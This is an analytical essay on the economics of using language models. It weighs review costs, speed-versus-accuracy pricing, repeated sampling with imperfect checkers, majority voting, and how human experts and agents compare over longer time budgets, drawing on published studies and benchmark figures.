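In GDPval, a professional's work on a task costs $361 on average. With one try by GPT-5, the average falls to $307, a saving of $54. If the reviewer catches nine out of ten catastrophic results, one will get through in about 550 tasks, over which the firm saves just under $30,000. A single error that costs more than that cancels the whole saving. The threshold is higher if professionals sometimes make errors as bad, because only the model's additional errors should count against it. But reviewers who have too much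 to read may catch fewer than nine in ten, which would lower it.

Checkers are likely to miss mistakes that leave the answer looking right. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asks whether it would be better to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through or dragged on. At a tax rate of 15%, losing the whole exclusion would cost her $37,500. Someone who checked each of the agent's statements would find no errors, and would have to think through Anna's situation afresh to notice the omission.

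### The same calculation for a security team

Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, built a similar model for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. Their example is a large company with 1,000 alerts a day, of which about 208 need an analyst to investigate and write them up. If working without a language model takes one unit of time, working with one takes:

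time = E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + β)

E is the model's accuracy. When the model's answer is right, the analyst needs a share η of the usual time, including writing the prompt and checking the output. When it is wrong, the analyst loses a share β of the usual time and also has to do the whole task by hand. Casoria and colleagues use an accuracy of 0.92 for their best model and set η at 0.75, based on studies in which security work went 22% to 30% faster with AI. They cautiously assume that analysts notice a mistake only after finishing the assisted attempt, so β is also 0.75. On average, a task then takes 0.83 of the usual time, which makes the analysts 1.2 times as fast.

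When β equals η, the formula simplifies to η + (1 − E). This is GDPval's average time divided by H, with η in place of (M + R) / H and E in place of w. The break-even rule is therefore the same, and the model saves time only if its accuracy is higher than the speed ratio. The security team's model has to be more than 75% accurate, compared with 28% on GDPval. The threshold is higher because an alert takes an analyst only 10 to 60 minutes without the model, so prompting and checking use up a much larger share of that time. Both models save less than a fifth of the time. GPT-5 was relatively quick to check but failed on most GDPval tasks, and the security model is usually right but takes long to check relative to the task.

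Setup costs can easily exceed such a small saving. Casoria and colleagues simulated six kinds of model, with 10,000 random draws for each set of assumptions, and most lost money. In the basic case, only accurate models rented from a provider were likely to pay off, and only if setup cost less than about 10% of the analysts' normal cost. Token prices made little difference.

These results may be too pessimistic. The studies behind the speed ratio measured total time, which presumably already included some time spent on wrong answers, so adding a penalty for errors may count some of that time twice. But the accuracy figures could be too high, because they come mainly from multiple-choice tests, and choosing the right option is easier than investigating an alert. Results also vary between people. In one of the trials that Casoria and colleagues cite, experts were about 26% slower with AI on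 one task.

The model becomes much more profitable if analysts stop checking correct answers, which reduces η to zero. The most accurate models could then break even with setup costs as high as 80% to 90% of the analysts' normal cost. Making mistakes immediately obvious, which reduces β to zero, raises that limit only to about 20%. So most of the potential saving comes from removing the human check, which is also the main protection against undetected errors. Casoria and colleagues put the average cost of a security breach in the United States at $10.22 million, and calculate that a fully automated team could afford one additional breach about every seven years. At 92% accuracy, counting each incident as one answer, the model would make more than 42,000 mistakes in that time. Automating would lose money if more than one of them led to a breach.

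## Do people and firms adopt language models for speed or for accuracy?

If checking a model's output takes up much of the time the model saves, people may use it for reasons other than speed. They may want better work than they could do alone, or they may prefer reviewing code to writing it. Asking them why they use it doesn't settle the question, because developers have judged poorly how much time AI saves them.

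Better evidence comes from choices in which only one thing changes. Some companies sell the same model at several speeds, so a customer who pays extra for the faster service is paying only for time. A customer who picks a slower and more expensive model presumably wants better answers. Even that customer may be trying to save time, because a model that fails less often leaves less work to redo, as the break-even rule for GDPval implies. The speed account is therefore testable only if it is narrowed to the claim that people choose models because the output arrives quickly and would give up some accuracy to get it sooner.

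### What providers charge for time and for quality

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models at up to three speeds: batch, for requests that can wait; standard; and fast mode, which generates tokens more quickly than standard. The table lists prices in dollars per million output tokens, from Anthropic's *Pricing* in November 2026 and OpenAI's *Pricing* in September 2026.

| Model | Batch | Standard | Fast |
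|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (short prompts) | $0.25 | $0.50 | not offered |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $5 | $10 | not offered |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $20 | $40 | $80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.60 | $1.20 | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $25 | $50 | $100 |

Customers pay half the standard price if they can wait for an answer and double if they want it sooner, a fourfold difference for the same answer. Price varies much more with capability. At standard speed, Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, and Astra about 42 times as much as Luna.

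Customers can also pay more for a slower answer. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, $75 for the same model in fast mode, and $180 for the slower gpt-5.5-pro. Astra's effort settings offer a similar choice. Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $0.82 per task at the lowest setting and $3.26 at the highest.

These prices reflect costs as well as demand. A provider that speeds up a model usually serves fewer users on the same chips, and the pro version probably does more computation per answer. Still, providers would have little reason to offer several speeds if all customers felt the same about waiting. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) compares the practice to airlines charging impatient travellers more. It also notes that newer chips sell at a premium even when their total throughput is about the same, which suggests some buyers care about latency specifically.

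Extra speed costs little compared with a programmer's time. Anthropic gives the example of an hour-long coding session in which Opus 5.5 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The tokens cost $0.50 at the standard rate and $1.00 in fast mode. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the writing takes five minutes, which fast mode could cut to two. The customer then pays an extra 50 cents to save three minutes, or $10 per hour saved. That price is worth it for almost any professional who has nothing else to do while the model writes.

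In February 2026, Anthropic launched fast mode at up to six times the standard rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For the same session with Opus 4.6, a customer would pay about $62 for each hour saved. Anthropic recommended fast mode for urgent work such as live debugging, and standard speed for long jobs that an agent does by itself. By Opus 4.8, Anthropic had cut the price to twice the standard rate, perhaps because fast service became cheaper to provide or because too few customers would pay six times as much.

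Anthropic currently charges the same for Opus 5.5 in fast mode as for the more capable Fable 5.2 at standard speed, for both input and output. The share of customers who chose each would show fairly directly whether they preferred speed or quality, but Anthropic's price list doesn't include those figures.

### What buyers choose

The closest available data come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use models from many companies. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* combines OpenRouter's records with some from Microsoft Azure. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, and no model leads in every kind of use. The price of models as good as the best of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold. Yet the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant, which suggests that buyers kept moving to better models instead of keeping the savings.

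More recent figures seem to support the opposite conclusion. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter go to models below the state of the art. The six models that handle most of the traffic deliver about 77% of the leading models' performance at 2.5% of Claude Fable 5's price.

But shares of tokens and shares of money can be very different. If all of the 84% cost 2.5% as much per token as the other 16%, the leading models would still account for 88% of the spending. The true figure is probably lower, because some leading models cost less than Fable 5. OpenRouter's customers also compare models more actively than a typical firm does. Even so, most of the spending quite possibly goes to the best models, even if cheap ones produce most of the text.

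### More use, little trust

Developers' use of AI tools and their distrust of the tools' accuracy both rose between 2024 and 2025. If people adopted models for their accuracy, trust should have risen with use. The share of developers using AI tools went from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which draws on an annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI* reports that the share who didn't trust the accuracy of AI output rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025.

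Many of the new users must have adopted AI for some reason other than confidence in its answers, though not necessarily for speed. Some employers may have required staff to use it, and late adopters may have been more sceptical to begin with. People who use a model every day also see more of its mistakes.

Stack Overflow asked about trust in more detail in its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). 48% of respondents said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 16% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions as well, and 12% did not trust it for most work. Stack Overflow counts 87% of respondents as having some trust, up from 31% a year earlier, but the new answer options probably explain much of that increase. A developer who trusts only what they can check might well have said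 they didn't trust AI when asked the older, more general question.

The figures for use are also hard to compare. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey used at least one AI tool at work. But Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow had changed the question from AI in the "development process" to AI in the respondent's "role at work", and no longer asked whether people were professional developers. The respondents also chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's website, blog or mailing list.

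When developers build software with AI, 67% use it to generate code in familiar areas and 61% to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). A programmer can often see within minutes that familiar code is wrong, while a mistake on a live system may reach customers before anyone notices it. The model is fast at both kinds of work, so the difference probably comes from the consequences of an error.

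Using AI for communication is even less popular. In Ardan Labs' summary, about 75% of respondents found AI useful for writing software, while 35% found it useful for communication. Another figure from the summary is that 46% neither used it for communication nor planned to. A model writes an email as quickly as a function, though it saves less time when the email is short.

Regular use is much less common outside software. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily and 53% used it at least a few times a year. Among the developers in Stack Overflow's survey who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them daily. The percentages aren't directly comparable because Gallup's include people who never use AI, but the gap is what one would expect if people relied most on AI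 for work they can test.

The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), which covers a survey by the software company Atlassian. Engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. If people kept using AI because it saved them a lot of time, some of them should have stopped, and Stack Overflow's figures show no sign of that. But people may find it harder to estimate the time saved once they have forgotten how long the work used to take.

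### Developers who felt faster

In a 2025 trial, the research organisation METR compared such estimates with measured times. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the language models Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took about 20% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

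The developers accepted less than 44% of what the model generated, so they spent much of the extra time prompting it and reviewing code they threw away. The result applies to a small group who knew their projects unusually well, and to models from early 2025. Someone new to a project might have saved time with the same tools.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but could not get a reliable answer from it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These developers had probably benefited from AI more than average, so their absence would make it look less helpful than it was. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at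 once.

These developers valued AI enough to turn down paid work without it, even after a trial in which a similar group had become slower with it. They may have been right that newer tools saved them time, or they may have liked AI because it made the work less tiring. Timing their work can't show whether they wanted to finish sooner or with less effort.

In *Does ChatGPT really help programmers?* (Bill, 2025), two programmers describe why the gains vary so much. Bob gave a model a whole 20-year-old program to reorganise and finished in half a day instead of a week. Alice asked for small changes to a program she already understood, and found that reviewing them carefully interrupted her train of thought. The developers METR studied were mostly in Alice's position.

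In a newer METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, randomly assigned. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. They saved about 3.6 hours, far more than the three minutes that fast mode saved in Anthropic's example session. The experiment was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured result, and no group worked without AI. But it shows why a customer in a hurry might sensibly choose the more capable model over the faster service.

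### Output now, repairs later

Gains in coding speed can also fade within months. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He, Courtney Miller and colleagues compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. In the first month after adoption, the Cursor projects added several times as many lines of code as expected, but most of that increase disappeared within about two months.

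The drop in quality lasted longer. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by roughly 30%, and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by roughly 40%. In the researchers' statistical model, these two changes account for much of the later slowdown. However, the projects had not chosen tools at random. The researchers also identified adopters by the Cursor settings files in their code, so some of the comparison projects may have used Cursor too. Some of the added complexity may just reflect the added code.

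Similarly, companies mostly use AI to write code faster, according to Hale's *'Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner'* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined 300 million work events at 718 firms. They estimated the effects of coding assistants and agents from the different dates on which the firms adopted them. Both tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, code reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

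These results fit a version of the speed explanation in which people adopt a tool for a gain they notice at once, such as code appearing on the screen. They may not notice the drawbacks until much later, and in a company it is often a colleague who has to deal with them.

### Work that could go faster but doesn't

If time savings were enough to drive adoption, people would use language models wherever the models saved time. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) looked for such savings across the US economy. They had a language model play a worker in each occupation, break a task into steps, and estimate how much time a chatbot would save on each step. They did this three times per task and took the median, then compared the estimates with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for.

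The estimated saving was at least 25% on 7,159 tasks, but 79.4% of those tasks had little or no Claude use. For example, few people seem to use Claude to administer construction contracts, although the simulation predicted savings for architects who do this, since a model could summarise clauses and write up calls with contractors.

The same data also partly support the view that people adopt language models for speed. Among the 2,017 tasks with noticeable use, 73.3% had an estimated time saving of at least 25%, compared with roughly a third of the other tasks on the US government's list. People are much more likely to use Claude for tasks where it could save time, but something else keeps them from using it for most of those tasks.

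Wan and colleagues suggest that firms have not yet developed the workflows and skills they need. They also identify privacy rules and proprietary systems as major obstacles, although they link these to tasks on which the estimated time saving was small. If an employee isn't allowed to show a chatbot a customer's file, the chatbot can't save much time on it.

Unreliable answers may be another reason. A simulated worker made the estimates, so no employer judged whether the results were good enough to use. A real employer who rejected many of the results would save less time or none. The 79.4% figure may also understate how much people use AI. A task counts as used only if it makes up at least 0.0025% of work-related traffic on Claude's website, so a rare task can fall short even if everyone who does it asks Claude for help. People may also use another company's model for the task.

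### When a cheaper, less accurate model is enough

Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). The better choice for a buyer depends on how much harm a failed task would do.

Let P be the price of one attempt by Opus and F the average cost of dealing with a failed attempt. The expected cost per task is then:

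Opus: P + 0.15 × F

Ergo: 0.1 × P + 0.35 × F

Ergo is cheaper than Opus when a failure costs less than 4.5 times Opus's price per task. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $7.09 per coding task for Astra at its highest effort setting. If Opus cost the same, Ergo would be cheaper as long as a failure cost less than about $32, or 38 minutes of work at the $50 an hour that METR paid.

Automatic tests can bring the cost of a failure well below that. If they catch every failure, a firm can give each task to Ergo first and pass only the failures to Opus. The average cost is 0.1 × P + 0.35 × P, or 45% of the price of using only Opus, and the two models together solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone. When mistakes are this easy to spot, a buyer can choose a model mainly on price and speed.

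The choice reverses when mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose a firm gives each model 100 tasks that it can't reliably test, and each failure costs $1,000 to repair later. Ergo saves about $640 in fees, but its 20 additional failures cost $20,000. Opus may not be worth using either, since its 15 failures would cost $15,000. For such work, accuracy determines whether a model is worth using at all, and a faster answer has little value if someone must redo the work to check it.

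## How is speed turned into accuracy, and where does that stop?

A model that usually gets a task wrong can still be useful if it is fast, because it can try again. Speed and accuracy are therefore not independent. Suppose each attempt has probability p of being right, whatever happened on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. This gives the formula for repeated sampling:

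chance that at least one attempt is right = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with ten attempts and 99.5% with 50. We estimated earlier that the matrix script takes 34 seconds. At that speed, 50 attempts take about 28 minutes one after another, or 34 seconds if 50 copies of the model work at once.

Someone still has to find the right answer among the 50. In Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, a model made 11 independent attempts at a problem whose answer is a single large integer, and one was right. A mathematician who didn't know the answer would have had no quick way to tell which one.

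### Trying up to 250 times

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated sampling can improve accuracy when a checker is available. One test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, with tests for checking each fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

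Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the set for $10.80. One attempt per problem solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An operator can run the attempts in large, cheap batches because nobody is waiting for any particular one.

### Why the formula promises too much

With p at 15.9% and 250 attempts, the formula gives a success rate of almost 100%, but Brown and colleagues measured 56%. The main reason for the gap is that 15.9% is an average over easy and hard problems. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt on half of its tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is 10%, for which the formula gives a 99.5% success rate after 50 attempts per task, but the model will solve only about half of the tasks.

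*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula gives an upper limit when p is an average, and that real results reach it only if every problem is equally hard. In a competition mathematics example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts succeeded 27% of the time on average, which implies that it would solve 96% of the problems within ten attempts. It solved only 61%, because it almost never succeeded on 44 of the 128 problems.

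The model's blind spots persist across attempts because the attempts all come from the same weights and request, and differ only in which tokens the program happened to pick. If the model doesn't know a theorem or misreads an ambiguous question, it will probably fail the same way every time. Bay and Yearick found that a small model's success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions of 256 attempts, so the formula works well for a single problem whose own p is known. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) likewise found that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with more attempts, while the average failure rate over a whole test falls much more slowly because a few very hard problems remain.

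GPT-5 showed the same pattern on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), it solved 29% of 290 problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. A second run added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then had GPT-5 try ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each, and it solved none of them. A better model achieved more than extra attempts did. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half of the same problems.

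### When the checker lets mistakes through

Most checkers accept some wrong answers. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. An attempt is right and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p) × f. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With p at 10%, accepted answers are right 69% of the time if the checker passes 5% of wrong answers, and 99% of the time if it passes 0.1%. The table shows how often a user who takes the first accepted answer gets a right one.

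| Attempts allowed | Perfect checker | Passes 0.1% of wrong answers | Passes 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 55% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 98.6% | 69% |
| 500 | 100% | 99.1% | 69% |

With the weakest of these checkers, 500 attempts are no better than 50. More speed gives the user more accepted answers without making them more reliable.

Harder tasks need stricter checkers. If p is 1% instead of 10%, only 17% of the answers that pass a checker with a 5% false-pass rate are right. For 99% of them to be right, the checker could pass only about one in every 10,000 wrong answers.

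On a mixture of easy and hard tasks, extra attempts can make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being right on half of the tasks and a 1% chance on the other half, and the checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. With one attempt per task, 87% of accepted answers are right. If the model instead retries each task until an answer is accepted, up to 50 times, only 57% are right, because it finishes the easy tasks early and most answers accepted later are wrong answers to hard ones.

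Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to find which accepted programs were correct. One exercise asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

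The study then weighed the harm of accepting a wrong program against the benefit of accepting a right one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even if computation was free. When the harm was large enough, it was best to make no attempts at all. Accepted programs from weaker models were also wrong more often, so some of those models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they tried.

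Iyengar found what looks like the opposite on the same exercises. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The two results are compatible. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are closer to correct code and harder to catch. If a model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its mistakes, 97% of its accepted programs are right. If a model is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its mistakes, 88% of its accepted programs are right. A firm that switches to a better model should therefore measure again how many mistakes its tests miss.

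Other language models can be much less strict checkers. Iyengar analysed eight models' verdicts on solutions to competition mathematics problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of right answers but also 51% of wrong ones. Taking a majority of nine verdicts hardly helped, raising these figures to 96% and 53%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and the final success rate rose by up to 4.8 percentage points. Adding judges helps only if they don't all accept the same wrong answers.

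A checker can also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests rejected at least one solution known to be correct. A fast model can often make up for this by trying again, unless it has only one attempt. When Iyengar applied a strict filter to single attempts at SWE-bench problems, the success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

### Taking a vote

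Without a checker, a user can ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. This works when the wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will win a vote over many attempts. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, more attempts make that answer more likely to win.

Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a small Llama model on each of 500 mathematics problems. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but voting, which selects the most common answer, found it for only 45% and improved little after about 64 attempts. Brown and colleagues saw a similar limit with a larger model. Increasing the attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share answered correctly by their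 best selection methods, which included voting and a model trained to score solutions, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one mathematics test, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without it. Such matches make a wrong answer more likely to win a vote, but reasoning also reduced the share of problems the model usually got wrong by a factor of 2.7. On that test, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

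Voting helps even less with numerical estimates if all the errors lean the same way. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.906 between two rough estimates by the same small model. Thirty estimates were therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones.

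Making the attempts more varied did not raise the score in *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), which tested the idea in a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems, one chip and a five-hour limit. Eight attempts with the same instructions averaged 39.3 points, while eight attempts divided among four strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, scored 38. A smaller model scored 31 with eight attempts per problem and 26 with 32 attempts, because each attempt had less time. The best result from voting was 42, but 20 attempts by the same model would include a right answer to about 45.5 problems on average. A good checker could recover some of that difference.

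### Longer reasoning and revision

A model can also use its time to make one longer attempt, or to revise an answer after feedback. The formula for repeated sampling doesn't apply in these cases, because each step depends on earlier steps. That dependence can be a large advantage, since the model can keep what already works.

Naskręcki's problem required seven steps. If each step independently had a 71% chance of success, the model would get the right answer about once in 11 attempts, so starting over after each wrong answer would take about 77 steps on average. If a checker could test every step, the model would need about ten steps, because it would repeat only the steps it got wrong.

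But a model that can see its previous answer may stay too close to it. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that independent attempts beat repeated revision on competition mathematics and programming, probably because the models explored less when revising. One model gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers to a problem, using the same faulty shortcut, when the right answer was 735. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth answers to another problem, even though it kept receiving the error from a failed test. The longer input did not seem to be the cause, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy. Using the same voting or selection method for both approaches didn't close the gap either.

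Other comparisons disagree about whether parallel attempts or longer reasoning works better. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with 16,000 tokens, parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate than telling a model to keep thinking. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that refining an answer repeatedly was more accurate than parallel attempts using the same amount of computation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), voting at each step of a long task helped a model much less than letting it reason. The results may differ because independent attempts suit problems that need a single good idea, while reasoning suits work in which every step builds on the last.

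Longer reasoning also produces a single answer, so nobody has to choose among several. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems at least once in ten runs, the same share as GPT-5.4 Pro, which does more computation per answer. To get that score from the ten runs, a user of GPT-5.4 would need a perfect checker to pick out the correct answers.

### Which work is easiest to check

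Some work is much easier to check than to do. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) adds web search, because anyone can click a link to see whether the page exists. Other work takes longer to check. Confirming every statement in an essay may take more time than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet is healthy takes years.

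The following table ranks five kinds of work, starting with the one that has the cheapest and strictest check.

| Work | Available check | What each check costs | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker such as Lean | Computer time | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Code with tests | Running the tests | Computer time | A case that no test covers |
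| Code that people must maintain | Tests and a programmer's review | A programmer's time | A design that makes later changes difficult |
| Legal or medical advice | An expert who knows the case | An expert's time | A missing warning or an unasked question |
| Strategy | Opinions beforehand, results afterwards | Months or years | A bad plan that succeeded by luck |

A proof checker accepts practically no invalid proofs, so even a very low p can be enough. This has helped AI systems prove open problems, because a computer can reject thousands of failed attempts without taking up a mathematician's time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark built this way, with 68 open problems written in Lean that AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. People still have to check that each Lean statement matches the original problem.

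Tests are less strict than proofs, but just as easy to repeat. When an agent can see its score, extra attempts can keep improving its results for a long time. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by joelbkr, reports that on METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, a single long attempt usually levels off, but the best score kept rising as the number of attempts grew. METR's staff had expected the gains to stop sooner, and they don't yet know which kinds of tasks fail to benefit.

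Retrying until the tests pass is not enough for code that people must maintain, because the maintainers in METR's study would probably still reject about half of the results. Having the model compare its own attempts may help a little. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), this raised scores on three SWE-bench tests by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points. The method worked better on BrowseComp, where answers are hard to find on the web but easy to confirm. There it achieved about 70% of the possible gain from choosing the best of three attempts.

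Legal and medical advice is expensive to check, but a client can pay for a second opinion. Strategy is harder to check because a company can't find out in advance whether a plan will work, however much it spends, and it can't repeat the same year 50 times to compare plans. In a comment on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks*, a reader makes a similar distinction and predicts that AI will take over work that is merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-check work.

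Speed therefore helps most when checking is automatic. Suppose one attempt in ten is right, each takes 34 seconds to write, and the check is perfect. If a computer checks each attempt in ten seconds, finding a right answer takes 7.3 minutes on average, and a model that writes twice as fast cuts this by 39%. If a person needs ten minutes per check, the average rises to about 106 minutes, and the faster model saves less than 3%. Running 50 copies at once would cut the time with automatic checking to under a minute, but a person would still have to check the attempts one by one.

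## Given unlimited time, do people still match or beat the models?

To estimate what people could do with unlimited time, researchers can give people and models longer and longer time budgets on the same task, plot how both scores rise, and see where the curves cross. Suppose a model were simply a person running s times as fast. Then:

model's score after t hours = person's score after s × t hours

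A model that differed from people only in being faster would lead at every time budget for as long as people kept improving, and people would never overtake it. So when people overtake a model, the model must also be worse than they are at something that matters more as the work goes on.

In 2024, people overtook the best models within a working day. Since then, the time they need has grown, and for some kinds of work no test has run long enough for people to overtake the models.

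### Research engineering in 2024

The best-known evidence in people's favor is METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which compared experts and agents on seven machine learning tasks under the same conditions. Each task came with a starting solution, between one and six powerful Nvidia chips, and a way to score progress. One task was to speed up a *kernel*, a small program that runs on such a chip. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The agents used o1-preview or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

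With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

Wijk and colleagues observed that the agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of those solutions were no better than the starting one, but a few were excellent, and both models produced kernels that beat those of all nine experts who tried. An agent that makes many quick attempts can do well early on by keeping its best one. The experts probably spent much of their first two hours working out how the task worked, which helped them later.

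However, no expert worked for 32 hours. The 32-hour figure is the best of several eight-hour attempts by different people, so it shows what a small group can do. One person working for 32 hours might learn more than the group did, or might run out of ideas after ten. The eight-hour crossing point also applies only to the models tested, which date from 2024.

### Two weeks on one puzzle

RectJoin, a 2022 problem from the Japanese programming contest company AtCoder, provides a much longer curve of human scores over time. Each contestant writes a program that receives a grid with some points marked. The program repeatedly picks three marked points and an unmarked one that together form a rectangle, then marks the unmarked one. Points far from the centre are worth more. Nobody knows the best possible score, so contestants could keep improving their programs for the full two weeks of the contest,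 which took place before modern coding agents were widely available.

In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each worked on the same problem in five 24-hour runs, submitting programs and revising them after seeing the scores. Both improved quickly for a few hours and levelled off within the day, although a single run could use up to 100 million tokens. The top contestants started more slowly, kept improving for days and finished far ahead.

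Repeated sampling offers a way to judge such curves, because a worker who only sampled would learn nothing from one attempt to the next. If a of these attempts compete against b others, each of the a + b attempts is equally likely to be the best of all. So:

chance that the a attempts win = a / (a + b)

A worker who makes twice as many attempts as another therefore wins two times out of three. Each doubling adds about 120 points on the Elo scale from chess, however many attempts the worker has already made, so the worker's rating plotted against the logarithm of time is a straight line. Ratings should rise faster than this line for people who learn from earlier attempts, and more slowly for people who are stuck.

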